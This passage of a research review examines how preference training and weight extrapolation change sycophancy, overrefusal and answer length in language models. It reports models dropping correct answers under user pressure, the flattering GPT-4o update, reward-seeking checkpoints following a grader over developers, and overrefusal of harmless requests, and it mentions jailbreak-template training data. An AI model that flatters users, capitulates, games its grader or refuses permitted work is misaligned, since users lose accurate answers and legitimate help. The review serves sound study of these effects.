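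Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile many of these results. They distinguish deference, in which a claim in the prompt influences the model's answer, from capitulation, in which the model drops an answer it has already given. They measured both in 13 checkpoints from five families of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

To measure deference, they compared the model's probabilities for each option with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The lead of the model's own answer $a$ over the suggested answer $b$ is

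$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the initial lead. A low switching rate can therefore mean that the push was small or that the initial lead was large.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggested answer 20%. The lead is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes the answer. After further training, the model might give the two answers 98% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. Even if the user's claim now pushed twice as hard, by 3, the answer would not change. An ordinary test would show less sycophancy even though the user's influence had doubled.

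This is close to what happened in several of the real models. Post-training (SFT and everything after it) made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy changed only slightly on most question sets. In OLMo 2 the lead grew at every stage, including DPO, and in Tülu 3 it grew through SFT and DPO. A larger preference update could thus lower the rate of changed answers just by making the model firmer, which would also make its wrong answers harder to correct.

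Every base model already deferred, and each gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family and dataset, and in 196 of 200 cases the difference had the same direction in the released model as in its base model. Much of the influence had little to do with trust, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Opinion tests also put the user's view in the prompt, so deference in base models fits the flat result that Perez and colleagues found.

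Capitulation followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, while post-trained models often dropped theirs. The released models dropped more than half of the answers in their least firmly held fifth and between 6 and 52% of those in their most firmly held fifth.

Capitulation was already present at the SFT checkpoints, so preference training was not always responsible for it. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest at the SFT checkpoint and DPO lowered it, as in the two studies above. Three separate research groups have found that Tülu 3's DPO stage reduced capitulation, which is the most consistent result in this literature so far. In OLMo 2, capitulation rose through SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage.

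### The average can stay the same while the weak points move

The largest study of this kind, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), covers 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Huang and Cai used 240 short accounts of people's actions, such as a narrator putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asked whether each action was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer, and they tested both possible verdicts for every account. The user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measured capitulation as how much more often the model reversed its verdict after the opposite opinion or the questioning than after the neutral remark.

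At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B reversed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark that expressed no disagreement. Without this control, much of the instability would have looked like sycophancy.

In most of the training histories, capitulation appeared before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised reversals by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. This effect grew to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of a later pretraining stage that introduced instruction-style data. In Apertus 8B, another open model, the effect stayed low until SFT and then rose from 10 to 27 points. Between the base and released models, the effect typically changed by 11 points, in either direction.

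This seems to contradict the finding by Yao and colleagues that base models mostly keep their answers when questioned. The number of possible answers may partly explain the difference. If the only verdicts are "wrong" and "acceptable", questioning one effectively suggests the other, and Yao and colleagues did find an exception on questions with two options. Huang and Cai's models were also questioned about verdicts they had not chosen, which may have made them more likely to switch.

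The direction of the change also depends on the subject matter. From the base model to the released Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to an opposing opinion fell on the moral accounts but rose from 39 to 50 points on a second set of true-or-false factual claims. These changes cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of the DPO stage.

Huang and Cai then examined which questions a model gives in on. They tested how well each checkpoint's responses to pressure on individual questions predicted the released model's, beyond what the checkpoint's behaviour without pressure already predicted. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no added information. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15, the SFT checkpoint 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. The reinforcement learning that followed had little effect on which questions the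 model gave in on.

The score rose from 0.53 to 0.92 during the DPO stage, so a large part of the final pattern formed then. The high score after DPO is less informative on its own, because a checkpoint close to the end of training will naturally resemble the released model. The pattern also depended more on the model's own training than on its base model. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a different model trained from the same base.

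A DPO stage can therefore leave the average rate of sycophancy almost unchanged while changing which questions trigger it. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which the released Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list of the same length made from its own DPO checkpoint contained 90% of them, compared with 50% for a list made from another model with the same base. A developer who increases the size of an update should retest individual questions, even if the average score has not changed.

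### Was the GPT-4o rollback a case of too much training?

The best-known increase in sycophancy came from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), mainly describes a change in the reward. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

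The mix of rewards can determine whether preference training reduces or increases sycophancy. Suppose the main reward gives a sycophantic answer 0.3 less than an honest one, while user ratings give it 0.5 more. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the sycophantic answer is 0.14 behind overall. With equal weights, it is 0.10 ahead. If a model starts out sycophantic 20% of the time, the ideal solution at β = 0.1 is sycophantic 6% of the time with the 80/20 weights and 40% with equal weights. With the 80/20 weights, a larger update would have reduced sycophancy further.

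OpenAI did not publish the size of the update or the weights of its rewards, so a larger update may have contributed to the sycophancy. Its pre-release evaluations would not have shown whether it did, because none of them tracked sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

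Longer training could also add to the problem, even if the reward stays the same. In the o3 study mentioned earlier, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more, which would be especially concerning if the grader rewards agreement.

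## Does more safety training make a model refuse harmless requests?

Safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests, but more of it doesn't always make the problem worse. In one DPO study, overrefusal rose sharply in two Llama models but stayed flat in a Qwen model even with 100,000 preference pairs. In another study, extra epochs left overrefusal unchanged or lowered it. The effect depends largely on the model and on whether the training data include harmless requests. Preference training on general data can make a model refuse less.

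### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

A model that learns to refuse one request also becomes more likely to refuse others that it represents in a similar way. Suppose a training step makes refusal $y$ more likely on a harmful prompt $x$. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the weights by $\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the same refusal on another prompt $x'$ then changes by

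$$\delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The dot product measures how strongly training on one prompt carries over to the other. The refusal spreads to the second prompt if the dot product is large and positive, but not if it is near zero.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a version of this formula to explain overrefusal. They trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions paired with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The study shows how refusal can spread, but because it used supervised safety tuning rather than preference optimization, it doesn't measure how much DPO or RLHF would spread refusal.

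After training, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But all three models refused 21 to 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 28 to 66% of those in OR-Bench.

Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability that the smallest model gave to a fixed list of refusals. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. The model still answered ordinary prompts well, so counting actual refusals would not have revealed the change.

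They also measured the carry-over between 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones that looked harmful. It was high at the start and hardly changed during training, so ordinary fine-tuning evidently did not teach the model to separate the two groups. The sample is small, and the calculation covers only the first token of each answer. But training the model to represent the two groups differently before safety tuning reduced overrefusal, which supports the explanation.

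A simple example shows how further training could do more harm than good. Suppose a model initially refuses 2% of all prompts, and training raises the log-odds of refusal on harmful ones. Suppose also that this effect carries over, so the log-odds rise 70% as fast on harmless prompts that look harmful and 20% as fast on ordinary prompts.

| Rise in log-odds on harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
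|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 29% | 14% | 4% |
| 6 | 89% | 58% | 6% |
| 9 | 99% | 92% | 11% |

The last step raises refusal of harmful prompts by 10 percentage points and refusal of harmless look-alikes by 34. Refusal of harmful prompts is already close to its maximum, while refusal of look-alikes can still rise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern when refusal is strengthened by changing a model's activations directly. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and then closed. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports a similar endpoint for fine-tuning on refusals alone, where the model refused almost all harmful prompts and its ability to tell harmless ones apart collapsed.

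Real training doesn't necessarily go that far. The push towards refusal fades once the model refuses reliably, and ordinary examples in the data push it towards answering.

The same reasoning extends to DPO. If the preferred answer $y_w$ is a refusal and the rejected answer $y_l$ is a harmful reply, one step changes the refusal's log-probability on another prompt by roughly

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x') \cdot \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

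DPO's push toward refusal weakens as the margin $\Delta$ grows, but it lasts longer with a smaller β. A smaller β should spread refusal to more harmless requests if training runs long enough.

No published study appears to test this prediction by varying β or KL distance and reporting results on XSTest or OR-Bench. Some safety studies check overrefusal at only one setting. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for example, checks XSTest at only one data size, 30,000. The best available evidence comes from studies that vary the number of preference pairs or epochs.

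### More safety pairs

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of preference pairs. Its dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 dangerous requests, each combined with jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. For each model tested, the rejected answers were the model's own unsafe ones, and the preferred answers were safe ones from two other models.

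The experiment applied DPO to the released chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). These models had already been through preference training, so the experiment measures the effect of an additional update.

Overrefusal on OR-Bench stayed roughly stable in three of the four models trained on up to about 6,500 pairs. But Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate climbed after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000, on both the full benchmark and its hard subset.

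Most of the models, including Llama 3.1 70B, got most of their safety improvement from the first 2,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 70B therefore gained relatively little safety from the next 2,000 pairs, while its overrefusal rose sharply. This is the clearest example so far of overrefusal growing faster than safety.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of prompts in the full benchmark and 70% in the hard subset. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate stayed flat even at 100,000. Overrefusal that is stable at 6,500 pairs may therefore still rise in a longer run. But the larger training sets also included unlabelled requests from three other sources, which may have contributed to the rise.

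The training settings probably don't explain the difference between models. The two large models had a learning rate ten times as high as the small ones, but their batches were eight times as large, so they took an eighth as many steps for the same number of pairs. Qwen 2.5 72B had the same settings as Llama 3.1 70B but did not show the same rise.

### More epochs on the same data

The main evidence that longer training need not increase overrefusal comes from Zhao, Cai and colleagues' *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025). They argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusal because its training signal weakens once the refusal is much more likely than the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still not very likely.

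Their alternative directly raises the probability of a refusal, including after the model has begun a harmful answer, and lowers the probability of harmful answers. A weighted version puts more emphasis on tokens such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal.

They compared these methods with DPO and supervised refusal training, using 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary instructions. The ordinary instructions had 80% of the weight in the loss:

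$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Each run lasted 10 epochs. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tracked from epoch to epoch, most of the safety gain came in the first epoch. Overrefusal on XSTest did not increase with further training and often fell. With the weighted method, overrefusal and the attack success rate fell together.

The final refusal rates are less reassuring:

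| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 42.2% |
| Supervised refusals | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Dual-objective | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Dual-objective, weighted | 44.0% | 44.0% |

Both models ended with a higher overrefusal rate than they started with, under both DPO and the weighted method. If Gemma's overrefusal did not rise in later epochs, the increase probably came early, as it did in the supervised experiment by Lu and colleagues. But Gemma's increases are under 2 points, or about six prompts.

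The starting refusal rates are also suspiciously high. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured about 4% for Llama 3 8B on XSTest. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) measured 5% for the same model and 2% for Gemma 2 2B. Zhao and colleagues describe a test set of 350 safe prompts, but the original XSTest has only 250, so their set may include some unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. In that case, a higher refusal rate would not be entirely bad.

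Across the methods Zhao and colleagues compared, a greater KL distance from the original model did not consistently go with more overrefusal. The models with supervised refusal training moved further from the original on malicious queries than the DPO models did, but they ended with less overrefusal. The weighted method moved the model furthest. Zhao and colleagues did not report how KL distance changed over the epochs, so we can't tell from this comparison how overrefusal changes when one method moves a model further.

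When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retested the weighted method on Gemma, overrefusal rose from 2% to 9%. They also varied the length of training for their own method, which runs DPO while gradually disabling the neurons most involved in refusal. Overrefusal was 3% after one epoch, 4% with the default length and 5% after four epochs. It rose with longer training, as the carry-over account predicts, but the test had only 100 prompts, so each increase is a single extra refusal.

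### Why do the results differ?

Harmless training data plausibly explain the difference. The Egida pairs contain only dangerous requests, so nothing in them discourages the model from refusing everything. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, most of the loss came from ordinary instructions. Once a model has learned to refuse the 400 harmful prompts, further epochs mainly reinforce its answers to those instructions.

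However, ordinary instructions alone are not enough to prevent overrefusal. Lu and colleagues used 20 of them for every refusal and still saw substantial overrefusal. The model also needs to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the obvious way to teach this is to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The evidence on harmless prompts that look harmful is mixed. When Lu and colleagues added XSTest's harmless prompts to the training data, refusal of those same prompts fell only from 34% to 26% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 21% to 16% in Llama 3 8B and from 27% to 25% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On OR-Bench, refusal fell from 66% to 47% in Qwen 2.5 7B, did not change in Llama 3 8B and rose slightly in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

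Dashtbani and Dmitrienko included 150 XSTest prompts in training and tested on the other 100. Overrefusal fell in two of their four models, stayed the same in one and rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma. They also tested Deep Refusal, an earlier safety method, which raised overrefusal in Llama 3 8B from 5% to 48% even though its training data include samples from both XSTest and OR-Bench. Training on harmless prompts that look harmful can therefore help, but strong enough training towards refusal can outweigh its effect.

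Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend leaving harmless data out. They mixed general preference pairs into Egida at several ratios, and every mixture gave less protection against attacks than the dangerous requests alone. But they compared the mixtures only on attacks, so their advice doesn't account for the possibility that a mixture might have prevented much of the overrefusal with a small loss of safety.

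Which preference pairs researchers use can matter more than how many. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs outperformed DPO on the larger original set.

The training objective also had a modest effect. With the same prompts, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate was 6 points higher after DPO than after supervised refusal training, possibly because DPO also lowers the probability of harmful answers. Instructions for a crime and for an ordinary computer task may begin in much the same way, so making the first less likely could make the second less likely too.

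Model size explains little of the difference in overrefusal between models. In the Egida experiments, overrefusal rose in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but not in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Model family seems to matter more, and although Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation for this in the developers' technical reports, they suspect differences in pretraining.

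### General preference training can reduce refusal

An experiment with OLMo 2 1B shows how pretraining could have such an effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took one early pretraining checkpoint and trained several copies on another 500 million tokens each. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All the copies then went through the same SFT, followed by DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset.

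After SFT, the web-text and safety-text copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. DPO then reduced refusal of harmful requests by an average of 32 points in the web-text copy and 24 points in the safety-text copy. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, refusal fell by 52 and 36 points, respectively. Two models that score about the same after SFT can therefore respond quite differently to the same preference update.

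These results also show that preference training does not inherently increase refusal. General preference data mostly favor helpful answers, and training on them can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, just as training it to refuse can make it reject harmless ones. Even reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, finding greatest common divisors, reduced refusal in both copies. A larger update of this kind might also reduce overrefusal, but here the models stopped refusing requests that the developers would want them to refuse.

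### How keyword counts can mislead

Many of these studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The search may wrongly flag a helpful reply such as "I'm sorry you're having trouble. You can stop the process with this command." It may also miss a refusal that politely changes the subject.

Counting refusals by keyword can be especially misleading when comparing updates of different sizes. Safety training teaches a model the wording of the preferred answers as well as when to refuse. If apologetic openings become more common as training continues, the keyword count can rise even when the model is still helping. In the Egida study, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues use a keyword list that includes phrases as common as "I don't" and "harm reduction", and they acknowledge that such a list can overstate refusal.

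Llama 3.1 70B's multiple-choice scores held up, but its written answers overlapped much less with the reference answers, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tentatively attribute to overrefusal. A change in wording would also reduce the overlap, so some of the measured increase in overrefusal may be a change in style, although it is hard to say how much.

Keyword counts can work well. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten phrases, and the results matched a trained classifier's on 97 to 99% of answers. Al Hasan and Biswas instead had two models from different families label each response. The two judges' overrefusal rates had a correlation of 0.99 across the evaluated models.

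### Was it "too much RLHF"?

In 2023, users often blamed "too much RLHF" when a new chat model refused harmless requests. Llama 2 was the best-known case. Another was Claude 2.1, which refused to explain how to kill all the Python processes on a server. Lambert considers this explanation inaccurate because, in his view, RLHF produced the cautious behaviour that developers had specified in their data guidelines. He adds that such refusals have become less prominent as companies have settled on a narrower set of harms.

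There is good evidence that instructions affect how often models refuse. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused far fewer safe prompts without its default system prompt. The user's wording can also have a large effect. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive and found that they generally refused more often when the prompt did not require an answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time with these prompts.

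The type of data evidently also determines whether refusal rises or falls, since safety pairs can increase it and general preference pairs can reduce it. The amount of training matters too. In the main Egida experiment, Llama 3.1 70B's overrefusal rose with the number of pairs even though the kind of data stayed the same. "Too much training on refusals alone" describes this case fairly well, though "too much RLHF" is a poor description of preference training in general.

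### Do safer models refuse more?

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between overrefusal and harmful compliance, which is how often a model produces unsafe content in response to a toxic prompt. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and had a harmful compliance rate of 0.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 7B had rates of 0.3% and 29.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata 7B, a Hindi model, did badly on both (40.7% and 11.7%).

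A model can therefore be safe without refusing many harmless requests. But the lack of correlation across models does not show how more safety training would change any one of them. More training might make each model refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike, and differences in how well the models tell the two apart could hide that pattern in the comparison. The two judges also agreed much less on harmful compliance (a correlation of 0.36) than on overrefusal, and noisy measurements make a real relationship harder to detect.

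Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits are stable within model families, but their results for Llama vary considerably. Overrefusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.1% in Llama 3 8B to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3% in Llama 3.3 70B, while harmful compliance rose from 0.3% to 0.5% and then 4.4%. This looks like a trade-off, though the models differ in size as well as training. But both rates fell between Qwen 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, overrefusal from 2.9% to 0.8% and harmful compliance from 0.3% to 0.2%. All of these models are well behind today's best, and the audit used only English prompts.

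## What happens when a trained update is extrapolated?

Extrapolation makes a finished update larger without further training. In published tests it usually raises chat scores, but about half of the average gain disappears when scores are corrected for answer length. Answers can get much longer when the update is extrapolated too far. No published extrapolation study appears to measure sycophancy or overrefusal, so the evidence on those two is indirect.

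### How weight extrapolation works

The extrapolated checkpoint adds α times the change in weights, from $\theta_0$ at the SFT checkpoint to $\theta_1$ after preference training, on top of the trained model:

$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this method ExPO in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the revised version of their weak-to-strong paper. To choose α, they had each candidate model answer about 1,000 held-out instructions, scored the answers with a separate reward model, and kept the value with the highest average score.

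Their explanation of why it works is a first-order approximation. Let $f(\theta)$ be any measure of behaviour that changes smoothly with the weights, and let $\gamma$ be the share of the update that one applies. If the update is small, then

$$f\big(\theta_0 + \gamma(\theta_1 - \theta_0)\big) \approx f(\theta_0) + \gamma\,\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ shows that the last product is about $f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_0)$, the change that training produced. Setting $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$ then gives

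$$f(\theta_2) \approx f(\theta_1) + \alpha\,\big[f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_0)\big]$$

If training raised a quality score by 10 points, extrapolating with α at 0.5 should add about 5 more.

Preference updates tend to be small. In a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, Zheng and colleagues measured a weight distance of 0.036 between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, compared with 0.99 between the pretrained and SFT checkpoints. They also interpolated between several SFT checkpoints and their preference-trained versions. The interpolated models' reward scores rose with $\gamma$ and stayed between those of the two endpoints. This shows that quality improves between the checkpoints, but not that it improves linearly or what happens beyond the trained model.

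For extrapolation to help, the difference in weights also has to come from training that improved the measure in question. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a pretrained model through its SFT version, the reward score fell. Extrapolating between separately trained chat models brought no benefit, and extrapolating between two SFT models built on different pretrained models produced a model that collapsed.

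### The same argument applies to side effects

Zheng and colleagues use the argument for answer quality, but nothing in it depends on $f$ being something desirable. It could equally be average answer length, the rate of agreement with mistaken users or the share of harmless requests refused. Let $q$ be the quality score and $s$ the side effect. Dividing one approximation by the other gives

$$\frac{s(\theta_2) - s(\theta_1)}{q(\theta_2) - q(\theta_1)} \approx \frac{s(\theta_1) - s(\theta_0)}{q(\theta_1) - q(\theta_0)}$$

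The factor α cancels out of the ratio of side effect to quality gain. If training added 100 tokens and 10 points of quality, extrapolation should also add 10 tokens per point. A side effect that shrank during training should keep shrinking under extrapolation.

Only curvature can change this ratio. Suppose that applying a share $\gamma$ of the update improves quality by $12\gamma - 2\gamma^2$ points and adds $80\gamma + 20\gamma^2$ tokens, so that quality bends down and length bends up:

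| α | Gain in quality | Extra tokens | Tokens per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained model) | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 165 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 240 | 15 |
| 2 | 18 | 420 | 23 |

The averages in the last column understate how many tokens each further point of quality adds. At the trained model, quality is rising by 8 points per unit of $\gamma$ and length by 120 tokens, so even a tiny extrapolation adds 15 tokens per point. Very close to the trained model, length and quality grow in a fixed proportion, but that proportion can already be worse than the one calculated by comparing the model before and after training.

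### Gains on twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models trained with DPO, iterative DPO or RLHF, ranging from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. The average gain in raw win rate on AlpacaEval was about 4.4 percentage points, but only 2.1 points after length control. The gap was widest for InternLM2-20B, which gained 10.1 points before length control and 2.4 after. The largest length-controlled gain was 4.5 points. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, the largest gain was 0.37.

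The obvious explanation is that extrapolation made answers longer and the judge rewarded the extra length. This would account for about half of the apparent improvement on average, and about three quarters for InternLM2-20B. The first-order argument also predicts that if an update has already made answers longer, extrapolating it will lengthen them further.

The gap doesn't prove that the models became more verbose, though. Win rates don't measure how long the answers were, and some of any extra length may have been useful detail. The correction is also a statistical estimate, and gains of a few points on the two scales are hard to compare when the model starts from a different rate on each.

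The way Zheng and colleagues chose α may have widened the gap. If the reward model scores long answers higher, as many do, the search will tend to pick an α that produces them. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.5, and seven of the twelve models did best at 0.5, so the reward for those seven might have kept rising with a larger α. The win rates cover only one value of α per model, so they can't show how the balance between quality and length changes as α grows.

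ExPO had mixed effects on other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, six models improved and six got worse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, while one Zephyr model rose from 11.4% to 27.3%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ExPO can amplify the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that sometimes comes with preference training.

All twelve models scored slightly or moderately higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This is mildly reassuring about truthfulness, but TruthfulQA doesn't test sycophancy, because its questions don't include a user's opinion that the model could adopt.

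### Extrapolating from partly trained models

The controlled experiments are more informative because they start from the same SFT checkpoint and vary the amount of DPO training. Zheng and colleagues trained Zephyr models for 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of one pass over the data, then found the best α for each. We can use their results to check the first-order rule. The "predicted" columns below extend a straight line from the SFT checkpoint's win rates (4.7% raw and 8.7% length-controlled) through each trained model's.

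| Training | Best α | Raw: trained | Predicted | Measured | Length-controlled: trained | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9% | 15.5% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 24.0% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7% | 17.7% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 20.2% |

In the second row, extrapolation after a fifth of the training raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the fully trained model's 17.3%. Including the search for α, this took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the full run.

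In the first three rows, the raw win rate rose more than the straight line predicts and the length-controlled win rate rose less. A likely explanation is that the advantage from length grew faster than the advantage from quality. The same improvement in log-odds adds more percentage points as a win rate approaches 50%, which can make low win rates rise faster than a straight line. But this applies to both win rates, so it can't explain why they departed from the line in opposite directions. Both predictions were nearly right for the fully trained model, where α was smallest.

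Length measurements on the held-out instructions fit this picture:

| Training | Average tokens, before and after | Gain in reward | Extra tokens per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 262 → 541 | 2.23 | 125 |
| 20% | 294 → 567 | 1.71 | 160 |
| 40% | 407 → 594 | 0.50 | 374 |

For the model given 40% of the training, extrapolating with an α of just 0.5 added 187 tokens to the average answer. If length had grown linearly, the SFT checkpoint's answers would have averaged only about 33 tokens. That is hardly possible, since the model given 10% of the training still averaged 262, so length must have grown faster than linearly. In this case, extrapolation worsened the trade-off between length and reward.

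The usable range of α was also narrow. For the model with 40% of the training, 0.5 was the best value, but 0.6 gave a lower reward than no extrapolation. For the model with 20%, the reward was highest at 2.5 and fell below its starting point at 4. When α was far too large, models wrote gibberish or failed to stop. Extra length at that stage indicates a broken model, so it shouldn't count as ordinary verbosity.

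Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model with 40% of the training had begun to rely on length as a shortcut, since preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. But if this reliance simply grew with more data, the fully trained model should have benefited even less from extrapolation. Instead, its length-controlled win rate rose by 2.8 points to 20.2%. The weak result at 40% may be partly specific to that run.

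### When the update itself carries more length

Zheng and colleagues also trained models on length-biased comparisons, which helps show how the content of an update affects extrapolation. With 20% of the training, the length-biased model's answers averaged 748 tokens before extrapolation. The best α for this model, 0.4, increased the average to 875 tokens but raised the reward by only 0.06. With 40% of the training, even an α of 0.1 did not raise the reward.

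Before extrapolation, the length-biased models had higher reward scores than the models trained on random comparisons, both at 10% of the training (4.62 against 3.59) and at 20% (5.05 against 4.37). Length, or something correlated with it, evidently raised the score. After extrapolation, the models trained on random comparisons scored much higher than the length-biased ones, at 5.82 and 6.08. A good score for a trained model therefore doesn't guarantee that its update is worth amplifying.

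Training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate on the same 20% of the comparisons had a similar effect to biased data. Answers became long at a small α, with little further improvement in reward, and the best extrapolated checkpoint was worse than the best one from the default settings. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which would mean the update contains more of the length shortcut. A higher learning rate also makes the update larger, so the same α moves the model further. That could explain why length grew at a smaller α, but not why the best reward was lower.

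Training longer and extrapolating further have different effects, because training can change the update's direction while extrapolation keeps it fixed. A developer who trains longer and then extrapolates may be amplifying an update that already contains more of the side effect.

### Extrapolating probabilities instead of weights

One can also extrapolate the model's output probabilities, which gives a direct link between α and β. Start from the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, in which the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Raising that ratio to the power $1+\alpha$ gives

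$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{1+\alpha} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the ideal solution for a smaller penalty, $\beta/(1+\alpha)$, so multiplying the difference in log-probability by $1+\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by the same factor. If $\alpha = 1$, a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ becomes the ideal model for $\beta = 0.05$.

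The earlier predictions for smaller β then also apply to extrapolation. In the worked example where sycophantic answers earned 0.5 more reward, the ideal model was sycophantic 40% of the time at β = 0.5. Extrapolating it would raise this to 65% at α = 1 and 97% at α = 4. The change is proportional to $1+\alpha$ here when measured in log-odds, but not in percentage points.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved this result and turned it into a practical method. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so they apply the formula to one token at a time. At each step, both models produce logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities. The method samples from

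$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[h_1 + \alpha(h_1 - h_0)\big]$$

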